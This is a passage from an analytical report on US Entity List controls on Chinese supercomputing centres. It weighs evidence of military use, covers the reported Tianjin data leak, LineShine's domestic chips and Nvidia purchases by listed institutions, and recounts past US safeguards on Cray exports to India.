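The Post did report one closer link. CARDC, Phytium, NUDT and the Tianjin centre were jointly developing Tianhe-3, a planned exascale machine. A photograph in China Daily's *Dedicated scientists help build supercomputer* (2022) shows scientists checking Tianhe-3 at the Tianjin centre. Institutes that help develop a computer usually hope to run their own programs on it, so there is good reason to suspect that CARDC has used Tianhe-3.

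### Weapons institutes with their own computers

China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), also has its own computers. The United States listed CAEP in 1997, but The Wall Street Journal found from procurement documents that it had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips since 2020. CAEP got the chips from resellers in China. Some were components for computing systems, and many went to its laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

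This is some evidence that China separates its most secret computing from its shared centres, as the United States, France and Britain do. CAEP has been buying hardware for fluid simulations that it could, in principle, have run in Tianjin or Guangzhou. But the documents don't show how large its systems are, and even if CAEP keeps its secret data on its own site, it might still send less sensitive work to a bigger machine elsewhere.

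A complaint from Mianyang suggests that weapons scientists have not always had enough computing power. Chen reports in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a leading scientist on a hypersonic weapon project, wrote in the *Chinese Science Bulletin* that the project's supercomputer was only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart. China already had some of the world's most powerful computers, but Ye's team may have been unable to use them, perhaps because the work was too secret for a shared centre. However, a team short of computing power also has a strong incentive to get access to such a centre.

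Military work could reach a centre through a university. CAEP supports outside research through the National Security Academic Fund, and *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that experts at hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries have co-written papers with the fund's money. If a university physicist with such a grant used a national centre to simulate how a metal behaves under shock, the centre would log the job under a university account. The work might be ordinary science, and CAEP might still find the results useful for warheads. Whether this counts as military use depends partly on how the term is defined, and two governments could easily define it differently.

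Published papers could settle some of these questions, because scientists usually thank the centre that gave them computing time. If weapons designers at CAEP or CARDC thanked the Guangzhou centre in a paper, that would be better evidence of use than any information about who built its computer. So would a tender in which a weapons institute buys time at a named centre.

American investigators have searched US-funded papers for links to the centres. *Containment Breach*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, has a section on research that was funded by the US Department of Energy and used China's national centres, which the section's heading describes as "Used for Defense and Nuclear Weapons Research and Development". These papers can prove that their own authors used the centres, but not that Chinese weapons designers did.

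### The files said to come from Tianjin

In early February 2026, a seller offered more than 10 petabytes of data, supposedly from the Tianjin centre. SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) dates the first sale notice to 4 February. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram, according to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The account said the data included aerospace, military and bioinformatics research and fusion simulations, and linked the data to NUDT and two state aircraft makers, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China.

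Analysts saw only a few gigabytes of the 10 petabytes the seller advertised. Five gigabytes would be one two-millionth of that total. The seller also presumably chose the samples to attract buyers, so analysts can't use them to estimate how much of the centre's work is military.

The most striking item is the bunker-buster report from 2025. *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, a review of the samples by the cybersecurity blogger NetAskari, says the report contains digital models of several targets, including bunkers, an aircraft carrier and the truck of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan recently acquired. It also came with a short animation, probably from a series of simulated tests. Target models are inputs to a simulation and animations are outputs, so if the file did come from Tianjin, somebody likely ran the simulation there.

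The report bears the Chinese marking for a secret with a ten-year term. "Secret" is the lowest of China's three levels of state secret, so CNN's phrase "highly classified defense documents" overstates this report's status. Still, it is surprising to find any state secret on a computer shared with thousands of outside clients. At least one Chinese weapons team apparently did not keep such data on a separate network, as weapons laboratories elsewhere do.

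Other files are more ambiguous. SpyCloud found a user manual for a computing cluster, a folder called "AeroStealth" on airflow around aircraft, and another folder on the stealth design of flying wings, which have no separate body or tail. The second folder refers to the X-47B, an American stealth drone. It looks like weapons work but could belong to academics, because Chinese engineers openly published a paper in 2025 that used the X-47B to demonstrate a design method. NetAskari thought most of the defence documents seemed unclassified and that one set of radar data might come from a weather radar.

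NetAskari and SpyCloud describe no files about nuclear weapons. The seller's list includes fusion simulation, but that could mean energy research. If the samples are genuine, they support the general American claim of military use but do not confirm the 2015 claim of nuclear explosive activities.

Several specialists believe the samples are real. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN they were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center." NetAskari also judged them genuine but acknowledged having no expertise in weapons, and SpyCloud used screenshots to trace them to Tianjin. These opinions are some evidence that the samples are real, since forging gigabytes of consistent technical files would take a lot of work. But all three looked at the same samples and judged mainly whether the contents fitted the centre. CNN could not verify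 the data's origin or FlamingChina's claims about it.

The claimed size is much more doubtful. NetAskari did not know whether the seller had 10 petabytes and thought somebody would eventually have noticed so much data leaving. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes the malware archivist Vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost at least $43,000 a month. A seller with a small but real haul would have a motive to exaggerate its size, so these doubts do little to discredit the samples.

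The asking prices also looked inconsistent. SpyCloud reported that the seller wanted 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, for everything, and converted this to about $320. NetAskari reported $3,000 just to see a list of the files, and CNN reported hundreds of thousands of dollars for full access. SpyCloud's conversion is probably too low by a factor of ten, because one Monero has cost well over $100 for years. The corrected price roughly matches NetAskari's, so the remaining disagreement is about what a buyer would get for it.

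CNN asked China's science ministry and internet regulator for comment, but they had not responded when the report came out, according to Underhill (2026) in *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China's Tianjin Supercomputing Hub*. Underhill still called the theft unconfirmed on 10 April. Fliegerfaust checked the Tianjin centre's public notices the same day and found nothing newer than June 2023. No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed. This silence doesn't indicate whether the leak was real, because a government might keep quiet about a real leak to protect its secrets, or about a false one because it saw no need to answer.

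### The civilian users

There is far more evidence of civilian use, though much of it comes from the centres themselves and from Chinese state media. Tianhe-1 had served more than 1,600 clients by the end of 2017 and was running about 1,400 tasks a day, according to Xinhua's *China's supercomputer Tianhe-1 serves 1,600 clients* (2018). By 2026 CNN put the centre's clients at more than 6,000. Fliegerfaust reports that the centre claims on its website to run more than 20,000 tasks a day and to have served nearly 10,000 institutions, which may include former clients.

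China Daily describes work at the Tianjin centre on the evolution of the universe and on protein structures for new drugs. The centre's list of fields adds weather forecasting, climate, new materials, brain science and aerospace. Aerospace could cover both airliners and missiles, so a centre with military users could publish an accurate list without mentioning them.

Li reports that direct users of the Guangzhou centre grew from fewer than 700 to 3,600 in 2018, including more than 500 companies, among them car makers, shipbuilders and wind-power firms. The appliance maker Midea has used the centre since 2017, and one of its engineers said calculations that took two to three weeks now take a day or two. A research institute of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology uses it to simulate the South China Sea and large biological molecules. Scientists have published results from Tianhe-2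 in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The centre has since added a newer system, Tianhe Xingyi, for AI training, data analysis and traditional simulation, according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023).

Chinese teams won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for supercomputer programs, in 2016 and 2017 with simulations they ran on the Wuxi centre's TaihuLight. The first modelled the movement of the atmosphere, and the second modelled the 1976 Tangshan earthquake. Sun Yat-sen University adds brain research to the civilian fields that officials list for LineShine at Shenzhen.

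American researchers used Tianhe machines at Tianjin and Guangzhou in more than 100 studies from 2016 to 2024, according to L.J. Eads, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst cited by The Washington Times (2025). The United States had already listed both centres. Some of the researchers worked at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories, the last of which designs nuclear weapons. The newspaper treats the studies as a security problem for the United States, but they are also good evidence of open research at the centres, because the American researchers had no reason to help China disguise a weapons facility.

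None of this rules out military use. A count of users doesn't show each user's share of node-hours, which is the relevant figure. If a single weapons institute had used a tenth of Tianhe-2's capacity throughout 2018, it would have made up only about 0.03 percent of the Guangzhou centre's users. A centre could truthfully report that more than 99 percent of its users were civilian and still make a large contribution to weapons design.

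### Grading the evidence

The table grades only the evidence of military work at each centre. No centre reaches "Documented", which would require something like a verified job record or a paper in which a weapons institute names the centre. Tianjin comes closest, because the samples, NUDT's role as co-founder and CARDC's part in Tianhe-3 together make military use there more likely than not.

Guangzhou has ties similar to Tianjin's and faces the same American allegation, but it gets a lower grade because there are no comparable files. The evidence for Changsha is weaker still because BIS did not specify where the alleged nuclear work took place. The grades for Changsha, Jinan, Wuxi, Zhengzhou and Chengdu are provisional. They are based on who built and hosts the centres and on American allegations, and a thorough search of Chinese papers and tenders could raise them.

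| Centre | Military ties | Evidence of military use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | NUDT co-founded it and built its machines; CARDC helped to develop Tianhe-3 | Samples of unverified origin, including a bunker-buster report; 2015 nuclear allegation | Probable |
| Guangzhou | NUDT co-founded it and built Tianhe-2; its director came from NUDT | 2015 nuclear allegation | Plausible |
| Changsha | NUDT built its machine | 2015 nuclear allegation, which may not concern this site | Plausible, but weaker |
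| Wuxi | TaihuLight belongs to the Jiangnan Institute's Sunway line | General 2021 allegation | Allegation only |
| Jinan | Its main machine belongs to the Sunway line | General 2021 allegation | Allegation only |
| Shenzhen | Its director came from NUDT | General 2021 allegation | Allegation only |
| Zhengzhou | Its builder, Sugon, has military customers, according to BIS | General 2021 allegation | Allegation only |
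| Chengdu | Its builder, Sugon, has military customers, according to BIS | No allegation in the 2015 or 2021 rules | Builder's ties only |

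## What did the listings achieve?

The United States kept Tianhe-2's operators from getting the Intel chips they wanted, which probably delayed the machine's upgrade by a year or two. China still built very fast supercomputers. LineShine, which runs on Chinese processors at a centre listed since 2021, has led the world ranking since June 2026. The listings also gave Chinese institutions a reason to publish less about their machines. No public evidence shows what effect the listings had on Chinese weapons.

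A ban may cut off an operator's access to a chip without making its machines much slower. Even if the ban slows improvement in the country's machines, a weapons institute may keep all its computing time.

### Tianhe-2A

NUDT replaced Tianhe-2's Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of its arithmetic, with its own Matrix-2000. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* reports that NUDT had planned the chip before the American ban and sped up its development afterwards. Each of the chip's 128 cores completes 16 double-precision operations per clock cycle at 1.2 GHz, for a peak speed of 2.46 teraflops. The Intel chip it replaced reached 1.0 teraflops, according to Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017). Knights Landing, the newer Intel model that Washington refused to license, reached about 3 teraflops.

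The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, kept its Intel host processors, which direct the accelerators' work. Feldman describes a plan for 17,792 nodes with two Matrix-2000 accelerators each. The accelerators would have supplied about 87 of the planned 95 petaflops. The final peak of 100.7 petaflops was about 8 percent below the 110 that NUDT had planned to reach with Intel parts.

The delay is harder to measure because the original date was uncertain. Some plans gave 2015, while TOP500 gave the goal as a machine of more than 100 petaflops in 2016. Intel didn't launch Knights Landing until mid-2016, so a licensed upgrade could hardly have arrived much sooner. HPCwire (2017) reported that in September 2017 NUDT had finished only about a quarter of the upgrade and expected to complete it that November.

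By then China had a faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which used no Intel processors. It appeared in June 2016, sixteen months after the 2015 listing. According to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017), each of its Chinese-designed processors reached about 3 teraflops, roughly the same as Knights Landing, the chip that Guangzhou couldn't buy.

The dates don't fit well with the claim, sometimes made, that TaihuLight proves the ban backfired. A new processor usually takes several years to design, so work on TaihuLight's must have begun before the ban in February 2015. The United States also didn't list the Wuxi centre until 2021, so Wuxi chose Chinese chips while it could still buy American ones. The ban may still have brought the existing Sunway programme more money or urgency.

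### The exascale machines

China probably had two exascale computers before the United States had one. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, reports that Sunway OceanLight, in Qingdao, was rumoured to be running in March 2021 and reached about 1.22 exaflops on Linpack. Tianhe-3 followed that October. An early version reached 1.3 exaflops, and Morgan thinks a completed version reached about 1.57 in December 2023. Frontier, the first American exascale machine, entered production in May 2022.

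Nobody submitted either Chinese machine to the ranking, so these figures come from leaks and estimates. Morgan also places Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou, but China Daily photographed it in Tianjin. He may be treating two related machines as one.

Research papers give some independent support. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes a new Sunway machine, apparently OceanLight, with 102,400 processors of 13.824 teraflops each. Together these give a peak of 1.42 exaflops, consistent with a measured speed of 1.22 exaflops.

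If the March 2021 date is right, OceanLight was running about a month before the United States listed its chip designers, so the listing can't have slowed the machine's construction. It could still have affected later repairs and upgrades.

| Machine | Running from | Main source of speed | Linpack, exaflops | Submitted to TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | 2016 | Sunway processors | 0.093 | Yes |
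| Tianhe-2A | 2017 or 2018 | Matrix-2000 accelerators | 0.061 | Yes |
| OceanLight | 2021 | Sunway processors | About 1.22 | No |
| Tianhe-3 | 2021 | NUDT's Matrix accelerators | About 1.3, later perhaps 1.57 | No |
| LineShine | 2025 | LX2 processors | 2.198 | Yes, in 2026 |

### Phytium and Hygon

The listings probably did more damage to chip companies that relied on foreign partners. Phytium designed its own processors but needed TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium within days of the April 2021 listing. Tianhe-3 still started up with Phytium processors in October 2021. Phytium may have had enough in stock by then, since chips take months to make after they are ordered. The 2022 product rule then extended the licence requirement to most chips that a foreign factory could make for Phytium.

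Hygon's server processors use technology that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture, and in 2017 The Next Platform predicted that one of China's three planned exascale machines would use it. A few weeks before the June 2019 listing, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the licence covered only one generation of chips. Hygon would therefore have had to design the next generation itself even without the listing, but afterwards it could no longer legally get American help without an export licence.

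Hygon's chips remain in use. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, calls ORISE a leading Chinese supercomputer. ORISE has a peak performance of 200 petaflops and 7,086 nodes, each with a 32-core Hygon processor and four Hygon accelerators. The paper compares the accelerators to AMD's MI60, a 2018 product. ORISE may be several years old, so the comparison doesn't prove that Hygon stopped improving its chips.

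The two early exascale machines Morgan describes came from the Sunway and Tianhe lines. There is much less evidence for a full-size exascale machine with AMD-derived chips. If that project did fall behind, the listings may have worked best against the programme that relied most on American technology. This would also explain why a state under export controls would favour designs it fully owns, even if they are slower at first.

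### LineShine

LineShine is the best test of whether the controls limited speed, because its designers worked under them from the start. Hardware development began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). By then the Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for two years, and the supercomputer rules of October 2022 were in force. Huang Xiaohui, the centre's deputy director, said her team had the full system running by the end of 2025 (Ling, 2026, *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine*). The listed centre had the world's fastest ranked computer about three years after hardware development began.

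Each node has two 304-core LX2 processors, so the ranked run used 22,680 nodes, or 45,360 processors. Ling puts the machine's total at 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets, so the run used nearly all of them.

The LX2 is also competitive as a single chip. Its double-precision peak is 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts, compared with 67 teraflops at about 700 watts for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that American rules have recently allowed some Chinese buyers to apply for. The LX2 is only about 10 percent slower at the arithmetic that physical simulation needs, although it is much slower at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

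LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its efficiency as 52 billion operations a second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would draw about 36 megawatts. If it ran at full load all year, the extra 6 megawatts would come to about 54 million kilowatt-hours, or some $5 million at ten cents each, which is a small cost for a country that wants the fastest computer in the world.

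A high Linpack score doesn't guarantee a useful machine, but LineShine also improved on HPCG, a test built around irregular data access. It reached 22 petaflops, about 59 times TaihuLight's 0.37, while its Linpack score is only about 24 times TaihuLight's. The Chinese designers therefore made the most progress in an area where their earlier machine was weak.

Scientists have also run large programs on LineShine. Dongarra counted 14 entries that used it for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and six of them became finalists. In one project, researchers screened ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Another used ten billion cells to simulate the airflow around a complete aircraft. By November, LineShine had supported 22 applications that each used more than ten million cores, according to *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (People's Daily, 2026).

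### Who made LineShine's chips?

Nobody has publicly documented who made the LX2 or on what process. Dongarra writes that the exact model, process and manufacturer are "not stated". Huang said the machine was fully independent, from hardware to core software, but the centre has not published the details outsiders would need to check this.

Huawei probably helped to design the chip. Morgan says it did, and Tom's Hardware notes that the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research says the same and that the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on Huawei servers. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a particle physics paper, used two Huawei products on LineShine, the BiSheng compiler and the Hyper MPI communication library. The software is only supporting evidence, because a centre could run it on a chip that Huawei didn't help to design.

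The case for a particular factory is weaker. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, the obvious candidate because American controls bar TSMC and the most advanced manufacturing equipment. It suggests SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. (Chipmakers label processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a denser and more efficient chip.) But TechInsights reports in *Trump Approves H200 Exports* that it has confirmed a newer SMIC process, close to 5 nanometres, in a phone chip. So even if SMIC is the right company, at least two processes are possible.

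It is also unclear where the memory came from. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. People's Daily calls this memory "homegrown", but South Korean and American companies made nearly all of the world's supply when the project began, so the designers could have used imported stock. Somebody would have to open and examine a processor to find out.

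If SMIC used American equipment to make the LX2, the product rule for footnote 4 entities would probably require a US licence to deliver it to the Shenzhen centre, even if the chip is otherwise fully Chinese. BIS has little power to enforce that requirement between a Chinese factory and a Chinese customer. It can restrict the equipment the factory buys, but that is a separate policy from listing the centre.

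### Nvidia products at listed institutions

LineShine uses no Nvidia chips, but other listed institutions were still buying Nvidia products in 2026. *Radio Free Asia's US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a purchase by the Jinan centre. The procurement notice, dated 17 June 2026, lists the RTX 5090 graphics card and the DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, for a research team working on edge computing. The price was 148,500 yuan, or about $21,000.

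The notice gives the quantity only as "one batch" and doesn't specify which version of the RTX 5090 the centre bought, though Nvidia makes special versions for China. Radio Free Asia's *美国列管的“济南超算中心” 今年仍采购英伟达AI产品* (2026), the longer Chinese version of the report, explains that Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China. A listed centre still needs a licence for it, so the purchase looks like a breach unless somebody had obtained one. But at that price, the centre bought desk equipment for one team and added almost nothing to its supercomputing capacity.

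The purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an are more serious. The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, describes an October 2026 record of the university buying two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The stated user was its management school. The case-by-case policy for H200 exports doesn't cover listed institutions.

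The university also rented Nvidia computing power under five contracts that year. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server full time, the price was about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. At that rate, the university could rent an H200 continuously for more than four and a half years for what it paid to buy one. The purchase price may include a scarcity premium, but there is little sign of one in the rental price.

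Under an April contract, another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan for time on at least 24 A100 chips to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. This is closer to the original worry about supercomputers, but 24 A100s have a combined double-precision peak of less than half a petaflop, compared with more than 2,700 petaflops for LineShine.

The 26 procurement and corporate records Baptista reviewed include purchases by other universities. Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800 chips for 489,000 yuan. Shenzhen University bought three H100s for 769,800 yuan. The records contain little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) adds that the H200 record doesn't confirm delivery. But Chinese law requires the buyer's agency to check that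 a supplier can fulfil an order, so the chips probably existed. The records don't prove that anyone used the chips for military work.

Purchases of two or three chips may be a sign that the ban is working on official sales to listed institutions, because institutions that could buy freely would order thousands. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The estimate doesn't show how many went to listed institutions, but a supply that large makes it easier for a listed university to find restricted chips.

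### Disappearing from the ranking

The change in disclosure is the best-supported effect, because people involved have stated their reasons. In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the *South China Morning Post* that submissions to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). The scientist was unnamed, but the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* gave a similar reason in 2024, writing that Chinese companies stayed out of the ranking because those that performed well risked an American blacklisting.

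Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, also speculated in 2023 that holding first place might lead Washington to restrict technology further, Ling reported. Global Times had an interest in blaming the United States, and Dongarra was guessing at other people's motives. Still, the fear was reasonable, because when BIS listed Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute in 2019, it cited their leading role in exascale development.

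The timing suggests that the 2015 listing alone didn't cause China to stop submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500. China submitted TaihuLight in 2016 and Tianhe-2A's improved score in 2018, although insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017. China did not submit its exascale systems, which started running after the 2019 listings. China's own list of its hundred fastest computers also omits them, so their owners were not just avoiding a foreign ranking.

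Owners may have had other reasons for secrecy. A submission normally names the processor, which could draw attention to a foreign factory that made it. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) mentions industry concern about whether Chinese supercomputers used TSMC chips. An owner could also have hidden a machine because it was used for military work or performed worse than rumour suggested.

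The Shenzhen centre risked little by submitting LineShine, since it was already on the Entity List under a presumption of denial, and it had a domestic machine to show off. These reasons don't fully explain the submission, because other Chinese centres were in much the same position and submitted nothing comparable. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) used both LineShine and a second exascale computer, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes. No machine of that description was among the top ten in November.

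As that paper shows, Chinese machines have not disappeared completely from public view, because scientists who want credit for large calculations have to describe the computer they used. The 2025 flame paper reports tests on a 256-node "LS pilot system" with LX2 processors, almost certainly an early part of LineShine, ten months before the machine entered the ranking. But papers reveal only the machines whose users publish, and weapons designers are the least likely to do so.

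Slashdot's *China Is Getting Secretive About Its Supercomputers* cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese secrecy had made it harder for the US government to know which country had the faster supercomputers. The secrecy also makes the 2022 rule harder to follow, because sellers must judge whether a customer's machine exceeds 100 petaflops and can no longer look up the largest ones.

### Did the controls speed China up or slow it down?

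Chinese state media argue that American pressure helped. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls the sanctions "a catalyst for innovation". The Matrix-2000 supports their argument, because NUDT sped up a chip it had already planned. A ban also guarantees domestic designers a customer, which can matter more to a young chip programme than a subsidy.

Several outside observers accept part of this argument. Experts told AFP (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026) that tighter chip controls limit supply in the short term but increase Beijing's incentive to develop its own chips. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a study whose conclusion is more favourable to China. Dongarra told Ling (*China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, 2026) that China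 could develop technology "as good as – or maybe even better than" existing products despite the controls.

But showing that the controls sped China up requires knowing how quickly it would have developed these chips without them. People's Daily itself traces the drive for self-reliance to the 1980s, when foreign staff supervised imported computers in China, so the listings reinforced a course China had already chosen.

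Defenders of the controls reply that China paid more and waited longer. They can cite the delay to Tianhe-2A and Morgan's description of China's first exascale machines, which used older manufacturing processes, ran hot, took up a lot of space and presumably cost a great deal. SemiAnalysis attributes SMIC's poor yields at 7 nanometres partly to export controls. Yield is the share of working chips on each silicon wafer, so halving it roughly doubles the cost of each working chip. According to The Standard, TechInsights thought in 2025 that the controls were probably still slowing SMIC.

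Most of this evidence concerns limits on chipmaking equipment, not the listing of computing centres. If LineShine's chips were expensive because SMIC lacked modern tools, they would have cost about as much even if the Shenzhen centre had never been on the Entity List. Estimating the cost of the controls as a whole would require comparing LineShine's price with that of an equally fast machine built from foreign chips, but the Shenzhen centre has not published a price.

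The Guangzhou and Wuxi centres allow a rough comparison for the early years. Guangzhou was listed in 2015 and reached a peak of about 100 petaflops two or three years later. Wuxi, which was not listed then, had 125 petaflops in 2016. But Wuxi used Chinese chips even though it could still buy Intel's, so the gap between the two centres mostly reflects the different schedules of two Chinese chip programmes.

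Jon Peddie Research writes that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions." That is right, but few defenders of the controls would now claim otherwise. With free access to foreign chips and factories, China might have reached two exaflops in 2023, or it might have bought American machines and never designed the LX2. The ranking can't show which would have happened.

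### The effect on weapons work

The listings were mainly meant to hinder military work, and there is no public measurement of whether they did. Tianhe-2, the computer in the 2015 US allegation, kept its existing Intel chips and continued to run, so anyone using it for nuclear simulation could carry on. At most, the US refusal to license more Intel chips delayed their share of the extra speed until Tianhe-2A was ready.

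That loss looks small in retrospect. The Intel upgrade would have added about 55 petaflops of peak speed. If the ban delayed it by 18 months, users lost as much computing in total as LineShine could theoretically supply in 11 days. The delay could still have mattered if designers needed an answer in 2016, but a delay leaves no lasting gap once a faster machine is available.

A shortage of computing also affects some users more than others. A government that considers warhead design urgent can put it first in the queue and make climate scientists wait. If a weapons institute needs a tenth of a centre's capacity, the centre could lose half its planned upgrade without the institute losing any computing time. The listings may therefore have hurt Chinese civilian science more than they hurt the weapons programme.

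On the other hand, users who work on weapons might depend on particular American software or parts that a general-purpose machine can't replace. The nuclear weapons laboratory CAEP kept obtaining Intel and Nvidia chips despite its own listing, which suggests that it found them useful. If it had to buy chips in small batches and keep old equipment running, it may have lost time in ways that supercomputer rankings wouldn't show.

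To measure the listings' effect, an analyst would need to know how much computing time the weapons institutes wanted, how much they got and which projects they postponed. China keeps those figures secret. American agencies may have estimates but have published none, and even good estimates would not show whether a delayed simulation had delayed a weapon. Problems with engines, materials or test flights can make a missile programme late even when it has computing time to spare.

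## How have states checked what an exported supercomputer is used for?

American officials have tried since the 1980s to find out what foreign buyers do with exported supercomputers. When they have visited at all, they have mostly learned only whether the machine was where the buyer said it would be. At a weather centre in New Delhi, they also controlled who used the computer, but this required permanent supervision of a machine used for only one task.

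A state can check whether an exported supercomputer is in place, who uses it, and what it computes, but each check requires different evidence. A visitor can confirm that the machine is in place by finding it and reading its serial number. To know who uses it, somebody has to monitor who enters the site and who logs in for as long as the machine runs. To know what it computes, somebody has to examine the programs and data, because nobody can tell a job's purpose from its size and running time.

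### The monsoon computer in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It could also have helped to design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. After a year of deadlock, negotiators had reached a tentative agreement on safeguards by December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The $15 million sale would be the first of such sensitive technology to a non-Western country.

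The two governments signed in October 1987. India was suffering a serious drought, and a government spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* said the computer was for monsoon and other agricultural research. That November, the minister K. Natwar Singh told India's upper house that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The X-MP/14 had one processor instead of two, but Singh pointed out that the processors were identical. The smaller machine could therefore run the same kinds of program, but more slowly.

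Supervision was the stronger safeguard. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the Cray at the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi was under direct American security until 1994. The American terms barred its use for space and nuclear work.

There is some evidence that the safeguards worked. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) describes an Indian newspaper report that engineers couldn't get access to the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials cited the report because they wanted to sell India another machine. But the Indian press had published it as a complaint about American highhandedness, so it probably wasn't written to make the safeguards look effective.

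It is easy to refuse engineers who ask openly to use the computer, but it would have been harder to catch an authorised forecaster who ran missile software for a colleague. Even so, a forecasting centre has few users and repeats much the same calculation every day, so a large extra job would have had a fair chance of being noticed.

The United States imposed similar terms on a Cray weather supercomputer in Hong Kong. Tech Monitor reports that cameras ran 24 hours a day and only a handful of officers with security clearance had access. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster at the observatory that owned the computer, was not allowed to use it.

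These terms would be unworkable at a centre with thousands of users. When American agencies argued over letting Israel buy a Cray that many university scientists would share, one official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray replied that bomb designers wouldn't risk exposing their data and software on an open network. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't verify what the machine is used for.

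### India builds its own

The second Indian sale fell through in December 1992, when India gave up on a $10 million machine that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. This followed a two-year dispute in Washington over how to prevent the machine's use for bombs and missiles. By then its technology was eleven years old, nobody else wanted it, and Cray was running it to test spare parts.

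India had meanwhile spent about $10 million developing a supercomputer called Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. The comparison is probably of peak speeds, and a program written for a Cray would have needed extensive rewriting to run well on 256 linked computers. But a Param cost $350,000, and the buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

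Lisa Kjaer of Cray complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought India's effort vindicated the policy, arguing that being able to make a pistol is no reason for someone to sell you an assault rifle. Both have a point, but the United States clearly lost a means of verification. It had supervisors beside the weather Cray because it had made them a condition of the sale. It had no right to supervise a Param, which India could use in its nuclear programme without asking anyone.

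### Pollution research at two weapons laboratories

In the autumn of 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk (Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 in Soviet times). Johnson, an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO, the audit office of Congress, now the Government Accountability Office), described the applications to a congressional subcommittee in April 1997. Press reports named the companies as IBM and Convex, and gave the stated use as monitoring pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere.

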